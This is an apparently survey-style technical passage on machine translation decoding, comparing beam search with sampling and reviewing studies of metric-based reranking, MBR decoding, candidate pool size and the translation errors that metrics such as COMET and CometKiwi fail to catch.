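Suppose a model is translating *Der Zug fährt um acht ab* and has written "The train". With invented probabilities, the next steps look like this:

| Step | Beam width 2 keeps | Beam width 3 also keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "leaves" (0.50), "departs" (0.30) | "The train", finished (0.15) |
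| 2 | "leaves at" (0.35), "departs at" (0.27) | "The train", finished (0.15) |
| 3 | "leaves at eight" (0.175), "leaves at 8" (0.14) | "The train", finished (0.15) |
| 4 | "leaves at eight", finished (0.14), "leaves at 8", finished (0.112) | "The train", finished (0.15) |

With a width of 2, the search returns "The train leaves at eight". With a width of 3, it returns "The train", because the probability of a finished output stays fixed while the probabilities of the others keep falling. The two translations in the final width-2 list differ only in how they write the number. The search dropped "departs" at step 3, where "departs at eight" had a probability of 0.135, just too low to keep.

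### Wide beams without a selection metric

In the example, the wider beam found a more probable output that was a worse translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern in real systems for eight language pairs. Quality peaked at beam widths between 4 and about 30, depending on the pair, and then fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. Dividing each log-probability by the output's length moved most peaks to widths between 30 and 50, but quality still fell at wider beams.

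Stahlberg and Byrne then tested exact search, which always finds the most probable output. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one, though it is still slow. On 2,169 English–German sentences, beam search missed the most probable output 57.7% of the time with a width of 10 and 53.6% of the time with a width of 100. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3 BLEU, while exact search scored 2.1 because the most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search therefore works partly because it often misses the most probable output.

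Banning empty outputs doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that minimum.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. BLEU fell by more than 20 points, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. With a tuned bonus for each word, the beam of 1,000 scored 0.8 BLEU higher than the uncorrected beam of 10, but slightly lower than the best corrected setting.

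*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang et al., 2018) reports that wide beams shorten translations in two ways. They are more likely to include the end marker at an early step, and the search then ranks shorter finished outputs above longer ones. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) traces most of the loss in quality to translations that are cut off early, and attributes this partly to training data with too many short sentences.

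Length is not the only fault that a wide beam brings out:

- Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, checked outputs by hand on text unlike the training data. For one standard system, the share of hallucinations was 44% higher, in relative terms, at a width of 50 than at a width of 1.
- *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language.
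- Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, cite an earlier finding that part of the loss comes from training examples whose "translation" is just a copy of the source.

All of this resembles metric exploitation, with the model's own probability as the selection score. The model assigns too much probability to some bad outputs, and a more thorough search finds more of them. A separate selection metric can help because it only has to score an empty or truncated output below some complete translation in the list.

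### Why beam lists leave a metric less to choose from

When a metric determines the final output, a wide beam mostly supplies more candidates. The invented lists below show how beam candidates typically differ from samples. The source sentence is *Der Zug fährt heute wegen des Sturms erst um acht ab* ("The train isn't leaving until eight today because of the storm").

| Beam list | Sampled list |
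|---|---|
| The train will not leave until eight today because of the storm. | The train will not leave until eight today because of the storm. |
| The train will not leave until 8 today because of the storm. | Because of the storm, today's train won't depart until eight. |
| The train won't leave until eight today because of the storm. | The storm is holding the train back until eight today. |
| The train will not leave until eight today due to the storm. | The train leaves at eight today because of the storm. |
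| The train will not depart until eight today because of the storm. | The train arrives at eight today because of the storm. |

Reranking the beam list with a metric can improve or worsen the translation only slightly. The sampled list has more natural wordings, but one of its translations loses the sense of delay and another gets the verb wrong. If the model had mistranslated *erst*, the whole beam list would probably share the mistake, while a sampled list might still contain a correct translation.

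The normal model from earlier puts rough numbers on this, because a smaller spread $s$ reduces the gain in quality and the winner's average error by the same factor. Suppose that sampled candidates have a spread of 10 points, while beam candidates have a spread of 3 but are 5 points better on average. Suppose also that the metric's errors average zero in both pools. With 50 candidates, the winner compares with an average sample as follows:

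| Pool | Quality, $r^2=0.25$ | Metric error, $r^2=0.25$ | Quality, $r^2=0.5$ | Metric error, $r^2=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | +5.6 | 16.9 | +11.2 | 11.2 |
| Beam list | +6.7 | 5.1 | +8.4 | 3.4 |

The beam list gives the better translation with the weaker metric, but the samples do with the stronger one. These figures are only a rough guide because beam candidates are not independent draws. Using the same $r^2$ for both pools may also favor the beam list, since a metric could rank nearly identical sentences less accurately.

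Chen and colleagues point out that beam search, unlike sampling, develops its candidates jointly, and that a wider beam's list may not include every candidate from a narrower beam's list. In QE reranking, widening the beam can therefore lower even the selection score, which adding samples never does.

### A direct comparison with 30 candidates

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *RMBR*, tested MBR decoding on German–English talks with 30 candidates from beam search or from ancestral sampling. They used early versions of COMET and BLEURT, whose scales differ from those in the previous sections. Selecting with BLEURT had very different effects on the two pools:

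| Candidates | Choice | BLEURT (selecting) | COMET (held out) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | most probable | 15.99 | 34.22 | 34.17 |
| Beam search | MBR with BLEURT | 22.00 | 33.10 | 33.01 |
| Ancestral samples | most probable | 10.62 | 21.37 | 29.33 |
| Ancestral samples | MBR with BLEURT | 19.74 | 9.12 | 22.81 |

BLEURT rose in both pools, but COMET fell by about 1 point with the beam list and by 12 with the samples. One would expect this if a narrow list leaves less room for metric exploitation. But the samples were also much worse to begin with, and the comparison did not include truncated sampling, which would have removed many of the worst ones.

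When Zhang and colleagues used the human reference to pick the candidate with the best BLEU score from each list, beam search also gave a better result than any of the sampling methods they tried. Thirty samples may be too few to make up for their lower average quality.

Near-duplicates in beam lists are a particular problem for MBR because they raise one another's average scores. Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU rose until they used about 21 of the 30 candidates as pseudo-references, then fell. They suggest that the end of the list contains poor translations that are very similar to each other. Repetition among independent samples at least reflects the model's probabilities, whereas a beam list includes each output once, whatever its probability.

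### Changing the beam width

The same team compared widths of 5, 30 and 50. Their regularized version of MBR adds three weighted terms to the COMET average: the translation model's log-probability, a quality estimation score and a language model's fluency score.

| Choice | Beam width | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 5 | 34.79 | 16.16 | 34.28 |
| Most probable | 30 | 34.22 | 15.99 | 34.17 |
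| Most probable | 50 | 33.84 | 15.87 | 34.10 |
| MBR with COMET | 5 | 36.65 | 16.03 | 34.19 |
| MBR with COMET | 30 | 42.53 | 17.78 | 34.55 |
| MBR with COMET | 50 | 43.50 | 18.27 | 34.57 |
| Regularized MBR | 5 | 37.67 | 18.70 | 35.28 |
| Regularized MBR | 30 | 42.24 | 20.60 | 36.19 |
| Regularized MBR | 50 | 42.62 | 21.54 | 36.24 |

Plain beam search got slightly worse on all three metrics as the beam widened. The drop was larger on an English–German news test, where COMET fell from 27.24 at a width of 5 to 20.32 at 30. Both versions of MBR improved with width on every metric. For MBR with COMET, the held-out BLEURT score rose too, which suggests not all of the gain came from exploiting COMET. Going from 30 to 50 candidates added little, especially on BLEU.

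Three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 sentences: plain beam search at a width of 5, and MBR at a width of 30 with COMET, BLEURT or BLEU. A method's score is the share of comparisons in which the annotators judged it better. MBR with COMET scored 0.281, MBR with BLEURT 0.129, MBR with BLEU 0.125 and plain beam search 0.120. Selecting with BLEURT had raised the BLEURT score by about 6 points over plain beam search, but it raised the human score by only 0.009. The annotators did not rate the regularized version or any list of 50, so there is no human comparison of the widths.

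### Up to 200 candidates, with human ratings

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues compared beam search, ancestral sampling and nucleus sampling as sources of candidates. They used two large models that had won a WMT competition and two small ones trained on about 200,000 examples each. The baseline was plain beam search with a width of 5.

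Ancestral samples mostly gave worse results than the baseline, regardless of the selection rule. One cause was label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. A small model trained without it produced better ancestral samples, but they were still worse than nucleus samples or beam lists. Selecting from nucleus samples or beam lists clearly raised COMET. For the large models, nucleus samples did slightly better than beam lists on COMET, while BLEU and chrF fell as the pool grew.

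The team therefore used nucleus samples for the large models and beam lists for the small ones, with 200 candidates for reranking and 50 for MBR. Besides reranking with a single metric, COMET-QE, they tried a tuned combination of four reference-free metrics and the model's log-probability, with weights chosen to maximize COMET on separate data. They also tried using the tuned reranker to shortlist candidates for MBR. Annotators rated the results from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the COMET score and then the human rating:

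| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.628 / 4.33 | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / 3.90 | 0.639 / 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79 | 0.613 / 4.05 |
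| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / 3.72 | 0.501 / 3.83 | 0.661 / 4.09 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised COMET scores in all four cases but never improved the human rating. COMET is closely related to COMET-QE, so it was a poor check on whether the translations had improved. In the human ratings, the other three methods were significantly better than beam search for both small models. For the large models, only the two-stage method in English–Russian was significantly better.

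COMET-QE also did poorly in professional MQM ratings of the large models. In English–Russian, it increased critical errors from 49 to 80, while the tuned reranker reduced them to 45 and cut major errors from 239 to 141. Combining metrics seems to have helped because a candidate had to score well on several at once.

Fernandes and colleagues also saw a possible sign of overfitting in the large English–German model. Among the MBR systems, the one using BLEURT had the best BLEURT score and the one using COMET had the best COMET score, but each did worse on the other's metric. With the small model, MBR with COMET was the best MBR system on every metric except BLEURT. The small model's candidates came from beam search, so a narrower pool could explain the difference, but the models and test texts also differed.

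The English–French result shows that beam lists do not prevent metric exploitation. Reranking 200 beam candidates with COMET-QE raised the COMET score but lowered the human rating from 3.92 to 3.63.

### Newer models

More recent work confirms that beam lists are narrow, with some exceptions. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) generated ten translations per sentence with NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, to train smaller models. The beam outputs were more alike than nucleus or top-k samples, even with diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and penalizes similarity between them.

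However, beam lists can include unlikely outputs. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues found that probability fell steadily down the list but stayed level across samples, which are all drawn in the same way. For short sentences, and for languages the model translated badly, many beam outputs were less probable than the median of 256 epsilon samples. When the model has few good alternatives, a wide beam fills its list with unlikely ones, and a selection metric might overrate some of them.

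Beam search usually gives less varied candidates than sampling, but short outputs can reverse this. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) compares ten beam outputs with ten samples on question answering. The beam outputs covered more of the model's probability and had fewer duplicates, because sampling often returned the same short answer several times. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), also on question answering, reports that ordinary beam search produced too many minor variations of one answer to be useful for reranking, so the researchers switched to diverse beam search.

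Beam search is still a good way to produce a single translation with a large language model. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 for German–English translation. Beam search with a width of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU and 83.9 COMET, compared with 39.2 and 83.5 for sampling at a temperature of 0.1.

Reranking samples can match or beat beam search. *GRRM* (2026) compares a beam of width 4 with four samples reranked by a reward model built for translation. Beam search remained competitive on BLEURT, but a language model acting as judge consistently scored the reranked samples higher. Beam search returned its most probable translation without reranking, so the experiment does not show how well the reward model would have done with the beam's four candidates.

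Variety also helps within sampled pools. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) tested four language models on translation from English into Spanish, Russian and German. For MBR, the difference in meaning among existing candidates was generally the best predictor of how much a sentence would gain from doubling its pool. But they used COMET to select the translations, evaluate them and measure their variety, so the extra gain could include exploitation.

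Sampling also takes less compute than beam search. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they translate, and beam search has to keep several versions of that text at every step. GRRM left beam search out of its tests of these models because it was too slow.

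## Translation quality as the pool grows to 1,024

Sampling can fill a pool of any size, given enough computation. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of how far this helps translation in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They repeatedly doubled the pool, from 1 candidate to 1,024. They used Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight language models, in five sizes from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, with no extra training for translation.

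The test texts came from WMT 2024 and covered seven language pairs. Six were high-resource, meaning they have plenty of training text: English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese. The seventh, English into Icelandic, was low-resource.

For each sentence, Tan and colleagues sampled 1,024 candidates at temperature 1 with a nucleus of 0.95, then selected the one with the highest CometKiwi score. They drew the smaller pools at random from the 1,024, five times for each size. The held-out metrics were BLEU, chrF++ (chrF with word sequences added), COMET, xCOMET, MetricX and Remedy, a metric Tan had helped develop from human preferences between translations.

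### High-resource languages

Averaged over the six high-resource pairs, every learned metric kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, at every model size. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. For English–Chinese, Tan and colleagues give exact scores at three pool sizes for four of the models:

| Model | $N$ | BLEU | chrF++ | Remedy | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET |
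|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | 3.50 | 70.94 |
| 3B | 8 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 65.25 | 2.84 | 74.72 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 65.82 | 2.58 | 77.70 |
| 7B | 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 64.59 | 3.10 | 73.62 |
| 7B | 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 66.60 | 2.52 | 77.00 |
| 7B | 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 67.01 | 2.31 | 79.12 |
| 14B | 1 | 37.5 | 31.8 | 66.75 | 2.61 | 76.36 |
| 14B | 8 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 67.43 | 2.31 | 79.06 |
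| 14B | 1,024 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 67.54 | 2.16 | 80.12 |
| 72B | 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 67.33 | 2.53 | 77.33 |
| 72B | 8 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 67.96 | 2.27 | 79.46 |
| 72B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 68.04 | 2.14 | 80.90 |

Most of the improvement came early. Dividing the gain at 8 candidates by the gain at 1,024 gives these shares:

| Model | Remedy | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| 7B | 83% | 73% | 61% |
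| 14B | 86% | 67% | 72% |
| 72B | 89% | 67% | 60% |

The normal model from earlier predicts a share of only 44%, the ratio of $m(8) = 1.42$ to $m(1024) = 3.25$. The real gains flattened sooner. Perhaps the models stopped producing better translations as the pool grew, or CometKiwi ranks candidates less accurately near the top of its scale. These scores fit both explanations.

xCOMET had the largest share of its gain still to come after 8 candidates in three of the four models. It is also a relative of the selection metric: it builds on CometKiwi's architecture, according to Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*. Some of its late gain may therefore come from errors that the two metrics share. For the 72B model, Remedy rose by 0.63 points over the first 8 candidates and by 0.08 over the next 1,016.

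Reranking even 1,024 candidates distorted the output much less than training a model to score well on a similar metric. Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that uses reinforcement learning to raise a Qwen2.5 model's scores on a larger version of CometKiwi. Compared with a single sample from the ordinary 7B model, the trained one had a better xCOMET score (78.0 against 73.6) but a much worse BLEU score (27.8 against 35.2). Reranking 1,024 candidates from the ordinary model gave an xCOMET score of 79.1 and a BLEU score of 35.4. The trained 3B model did worse than a single ordinary sample on all five metrics in their table. Best-of-$N$ can make an output at most $N$ times as likely as before, while training has no such limit.

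### What a pool of one means

Tan and colleagues start from a single random sample at temperature 1. Few people would translate that way, since greedy decoding also produces one translation and usually a better one. Some of the early rise in these curves probably only makes up for this poor baseline.

English–German results from Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, give an idea of how much. They sampled five candidates at the milder temperature of 0.6, with a nucleus of 0.9, and let CometKiwi choose. The BLEURT scores were:

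| Model | Random sample | Greedy decoding | Best of five | Share of the gain from greedy decoding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 2.9B | 58.4 | 66.4 | 70.0 | 69% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 65.7 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 26% |
| TowerBase, 7B | 72.8 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 12% |

For the weakest model, greedy decoding gave over two thirds of the improvement without any selection. TowerBase, which had further training for translation, gained little from greedy decoding and more from reranking. A temperature of 1 makes single samples worse, so the baseline could matter even more for the small Qwen models.

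### The English–Japanese ratings

Tan and colleagues also had four bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations on the ESA scale, where higher is better:

| Model | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Every model improved by 5 to 23 points, and the 72B model ended slightly above the human translations, which averaged 73.5. This is good evidence that selecting from a very large pool can improve actual translation quality as well as metric scores.

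Much of this did not show up in the surface metrics. A small model never scored higher than a larger one on BLEU or chrF++, however many candidates it had, but annotators judged each model with 1,024 candidates better than a single sample from the next size up. Tan and colleagues say that small models with 1,024 candidates "consistently outperform" larger ones with a single sample. This slightly overstates the result, because the 3B model's reranked output scored 62.2, well below single samples from the 32B and 72B models.

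The ratings cover only 50 segments per model size. If segment scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 2.8 points for each average and 4 points for the difference between two independent averages. Either of the gains of 5 or 6 points for the two largest models could then be noise on its own, but all five models moved in the same direction, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. The 7B model's single samples also scored below the 3B model's, probably because so few segments were rated.

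The annotators also did not rate any pool size between 1 and 1,024, so their ratings can't show whether, for example, quality kept rising, levelled off at 8 candidates, or peaked at 100 and then fell by a few points.

The baseline may also help explain why these annotators saw large gains, while those who rated Gemini's translations saw no gain over greedy decoding when a single metric was used to select them.

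In practice the large pools are also hard to justify by cost. The model processes its prompt once but has to write every candidate in full, so Tan and colleagues estimate the cost of generation as

$$2\theta\,(P+N\,T)$$

operations, where $\theta$ is the number of parameters, $P$ the length of the prompt in tokens and $T$ the length of a translation. CometKiwi adds a smaller amount per candidate. With a prompt of 100 tokens and translations of 50, one sample from the 72B model takes about 22 trillion operations. Eight from the 14B model take 14 trillion, and 1,024 from the 3B model take over 300 trillion.

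In the English–Chinese table, the 14B model with 8 candidates beats a single sample from the 72B model on all three learned metrics and needs about 28 GB of memory instead of 114 GB. But this was an exception, and larger models usually did better than small ones with huge pools for the same amount of computation.

### How English–Icelandic went wrong

For English–Icelandic, chrF++ fell substantially as the pool grew, for every model except the 72B one. The learned metrics all rose.

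Tan and colleagues traced one sentence, about official oversight of jails, through six pool sizes. CometKiwi selected these outputs:

| $N$ | CometKiwi | Selected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Icelandic-looking text that makes no sense |
| 4 | 0.31 | more of the same |
| 16 | 0.36 | more of the same, with "Task force" left in English |
| 64 | 0.36 | more of the same, with a Polish word |
| 256 | 0.41 | Icelandic-looking text with a long passage in Chinese |
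| 1,024 | 0.80 | Chinese, except for the first two letters |

CometKiwi's low scores for the Icelandic gibberish were about right, and it scored the Chinese output like a good translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), sentences with shuffled words averaged between 0.23 and 0.39 on CometKiwi, depending on the language pair, while output from a real translation system averaged about 0.79.

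The Chinese output was a good translation in the sense that it conveys most of the English source, but it is in the wrong language. CometKiwi takes only the source and the candidate as input, and neither specifies the language the user asked for. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a metric without a reference therefore cannot detect the error. Such a metric can still penalise a copy of the source, as Kocmi and colleagues found at WMT 2025, because the source is one of its inputs.

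The score jumped between 256 and 1,024 candidates, as expected if the metric overrates a rare kind of output. Candidates almost entirely in Chinese were presumably too rare to appear in the smaller pools, but once one appeared, it scored far higher than any candidate in Icelandic.

### Why a weak generator makes the blind spot worse

The same flaw in CometKiwi would do little harm to a model that writes good Icelandic. Suppose that one draw in 1,000 comes out in Chinese and scores 0.80, and compare two generators under the normal model:

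- A weak generator's Icelandic candidates average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 1,024 averages about 0.40, so a Chinese candidate wins whenever the pool contains one, which is 64% of the time.
- A strong generator's candidates average 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 1,024 averages about 0.91, so a Chinese candidate almost always loses.

These numbers are invented, but the weak generator's scores are close to those in the published example. A strong generator would also drift into Chinese less often, which is consistent with chrF++ not falling for the 72B model.

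A weak generator does not cause the failure by itself. When XGLM translated from Chinese into English, 59% of its random samples shared almost nothing with the human translation. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis found that reranking five candidates with CometKiwi cut this share to 17%. Reranking helped because the metric could detect most of the bad outputs. MBR decoding with COMET reduced the share only to 35%, probably because most of its pseudo-references were also bad.

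It is also not enough for one of the languages to be low-resource. In the opposite direction, from Icelandic into English, Llama 2 may have processed the Icelandic poorly but could write English, and CometKiwi's pick from five of its translations beat a random sample on both BLEURT (54.9 against 49.9) and BLEU (15.0 against 13.7).

The rise in the held-out metrics is more worrying, since they had a human translation in Icelandic to compare against. Zouhar and colleagues' tests suggest an explanation. They gave the reference-based version of COMET several kinds of output for English–Russian:

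| Output | COMET |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Fluent but unrelated Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Nothing | 0.316 |

Switching from Russian to Chinese would lower a good system's held-out metric score by 0.32, which anyone checking the results would notice. But the same switch raises the score of a system whose Russian is no better than unrelated text. The held-out metric therefore doesn't reveal wrong-language output when the selection metric is most likely to cause it.

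chrF++ did give a warning, because Chinese and Icelandic share no letters. A fall in chrF++ is ambiguous when it is small, as in the high-resource pairs, where it probably reflects different wording. A large fall is a good reason to read some of the output.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend identifying the language of each output, setting the score to zero if the language is wrong, and also checking an overlap metric. A language check before selection would have removed the Chinese candidate, though perhaps not the half-Chinese one selected at a pool size of 256. It would not have produced good Icelandic, since the other selected outputs were gibberish.

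Weak generators expose other metric flaws too. For German–English, CometKiwi gave empty outputs an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.45 for fluent but unrelated sentences. It might therefore rank an empty output first in a pool where the other English candidates are all very poor.

Tan and colleagues describe severe language mixing in the Icelandic translations as frequent but give no count, and no Icelandic speakers rated the translations. The evidence that selection made the translations worse consists of the chrF++ scores, the example and the known gap in the metric, which together are fairly convincing.

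### Earlier pool-size curves

Some older experiments found that improvement stopped much sooner. Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained an English–German model with 551 million parameters and drew candidates by epsilon sampling. For MBR decoding, they used BLEURT as the selection metric and the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references. They also reranked 1,024 candidates in two ways. In this version of MetricX, higher is better:

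| Selection | Pool size | MetricX | COMET | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.2 | 85.8 | 1.81 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 5 | 81.1 | 85.7 | – |
| MBR with BLEURT | 50 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 1.41 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1,024 | 82.9 | 87.0 | – |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1,024 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 1.50 |
| Reranking with the model's own predictions | 1,024 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 2.07 |

With MBR, COMET scores levelled off at about 50 candidates. Increasing the pool to 1,024 added 0.2 points and took over 400 times as many metric evaluations. With only 5 candidates, MBR scored no better on COMET than ordinary decoding, perhaps because an average over so few pseudo-references is unreliable.

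The last row is a clear case of metric exploitation in a large pool. Tomani and colleagues trained a version of the model to write a quality label after each translation, then used these labels to rank its own 1,024 samples. COMET scores were significantly higher than with ordinary decoding, even though COMET was not used for the selection, but professional translators found more errors (2.07 points, compared with 1.81 for ordinary decoding).

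The labels had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of single segments, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX. With the same number of candidates, selecting with MetricX-QE reduced the errors to 1.50. The comparison is imperfect because learning to write labels could also have changed the translations.

Another version of the model was trained on examples with the quality label attached to the source, so users could request the best quality. Because its candidates were better, MBR with only 5 of them scored 86.9 on COMET, about the same as MBR with 1,024 candidates from the ordinary model.

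Vernikos and Popescu-Belis tested a method called QE-fusion on pools of 5 to 200 candidates from XGLM. QE-fusion starts with the candidate that CometKiwi scores highest and finds the phrases where the others differ from it. It swaps in each alternative, scores the results with CometKiwi and keeps the best. On BLEURT, fusion beat plain reranking at every pool size. With up to 25 candidates, it matched an oracle that used the human translation to pick the candidate with the best COMET score.

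Fusion can create translations that are not in the candidate pool, so pool size no longer measures how many texts the metric can select from. More than half of the translations that fusion made from 5 candidates did not appear even among 200 samples. Each swap also adds a chance that CometKiwi will overrate a translation, and Vernikos and Popescu-Belis had not yet finished a human evaluation that could show whether it did.

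Heineman and colleagues varied both the prompt and the pool size, using up to 500 candidates. They translated from English into Czech with ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised for translation, and used COMET for MBR. With one prompt, raising the pool from 10 candidates to 100 increased COMET from 87.2 to 88.9. Drawing the 100 candidates from many prompts, each with different example translations, raised it to as much as 90.4.

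COMET both selected and scored these outputs, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of better translation on its own. In a separate comparison where COMET selected the outputs, using many prompts also raised the xCOMET score, from 73.4 to 76.7. Extra prompts made little difference for French, German and Russian.

Larger pools may also improve translation of whole documents. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* reports BLEURT gains of 2.00 points with 2 candidates and 5.09 with 32.

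### Why the reported plateaus differ

The curves that reach about 1,000 candidates disagree on where improvement stops:

| Study | Generator | Sampler | Selection | Evaluation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues (2021) | 375M translation model | ancestral | MBR with BLEURT | BLEURT | still rising at 1,000 |
| Tomani and colleagues | 551M translation model | epsilon | MBR with BLEURT | COMET | flat from about 50 |
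| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 72B | nucleus 0.95 | reranking with CometKiwi | learned metrics | still rising at 1,024 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 72B | nucleus 0.95 | reranking with CometKiwi | BLEU and chrF++ | peak at about 16 to 32 |

The evaluation metric probably explains much of this. The two Tan rows give scores for the same translations under different metrics. The first two rows both used BLEURT for MBR in English–German, but Freitag and colleagues also evaluated the results with BLEURT, which rewards translations that exploit its errors. Trabelsi and colleagues also found that the selection metric kept rising after held-out COMET peaked at 64 candidates. The metrics still diverge with newer models. When Chen and colleagues reranked all 512 candidates, the results scored higher on CometKiwi but lower on chrF++ than when sampling stopped early.

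The number of candidates worth generating depends on the sampling method. Ancestral sampling produces many poor translations, so it may need a large pool to match the quality that epsilon sampling reaches with a small one. Lowering the temperature makes quality plateau at an even smaller pool size.

A stronger generator starts closer to the maximum score, so it has less room to gain from a larger pool. In English–Chinese translation, 1,024 candidates raised the Remedy score by 3.3 points for the 3B model and 0.7 points for the 72B model. Both models had over 80% of their gain by 8 candidates, so the 72B model's curve looks flatter mainly because its total gain is smaller. Heineman and colleagues suggest that strong models also produce more similar candidates, which would explain why GPT-4 gained less than ALMA from extra prompts.

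The effect of pool size also depends on the selection rule. When MBR uses the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, a larger pool also adds pseudo-references, which help most when the pool is small. A more accurate metric should delay the plateau in quality, because it can still separate good candidates from overrated ones when many have high scores.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Tomani and colleagues called their curve flat, although COMET rose by 0.2 points between 50 and 1,024 candidates. Tan and colleagues said gains persisted to 1,024, although Remedy rose by only 0.08 between 8 and 1,024 candidates for their largest model in English–Chinese. Human ratings at several pool sizes would show whether such small differences matter to readers, but none of these studies collected them.

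## Which errors metric-selected translations contain

Most of the human ratings so far give one number per translation, which doesn't show what kinds of errors the selected translations contain. Some errors are obvious, like the Chinese output that CometKiwi selected for an Icelandic translation. Others are easy to miss because the sentence reads well and only a date, a name or one claim is wrong.

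### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for errors that COMET fails to detect. They trained a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model. For each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 ancestral samples, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. They selected translations with BLEU, chrF++ and two early versions of COMET (2020 and 2021).

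COMET sometimes chose a translation with a wrong number or name even though most of the samples had the right one. One selected translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. Another misspelled the name of Algeria's President Tebboune as "Tebboene".

To measure this, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human translation. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall both when a number or name is missing and when an extra one appears. Higher is better:

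| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
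| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Beam search did better than every selection method in all four columns. Some of this gap probably comes from ancestral sampling, since BLEU and chrF++ also did worse than beam search. All the metrics chose from the same samples, so the differences between their results come from the metrics. The 2020 version of COMET did worse than both lexical metrics on numbers. On names, it was clearly worse for English–German and about level with BLEU for German–English.

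The automatic check also counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

Many of the 2021 version's errors came from the pseudo-references. When it was used to choose the sample closest to two human translations instead, its F1 score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for English–German. The 2020 version's scores hardly changed, so better references would not have fixed its errors.

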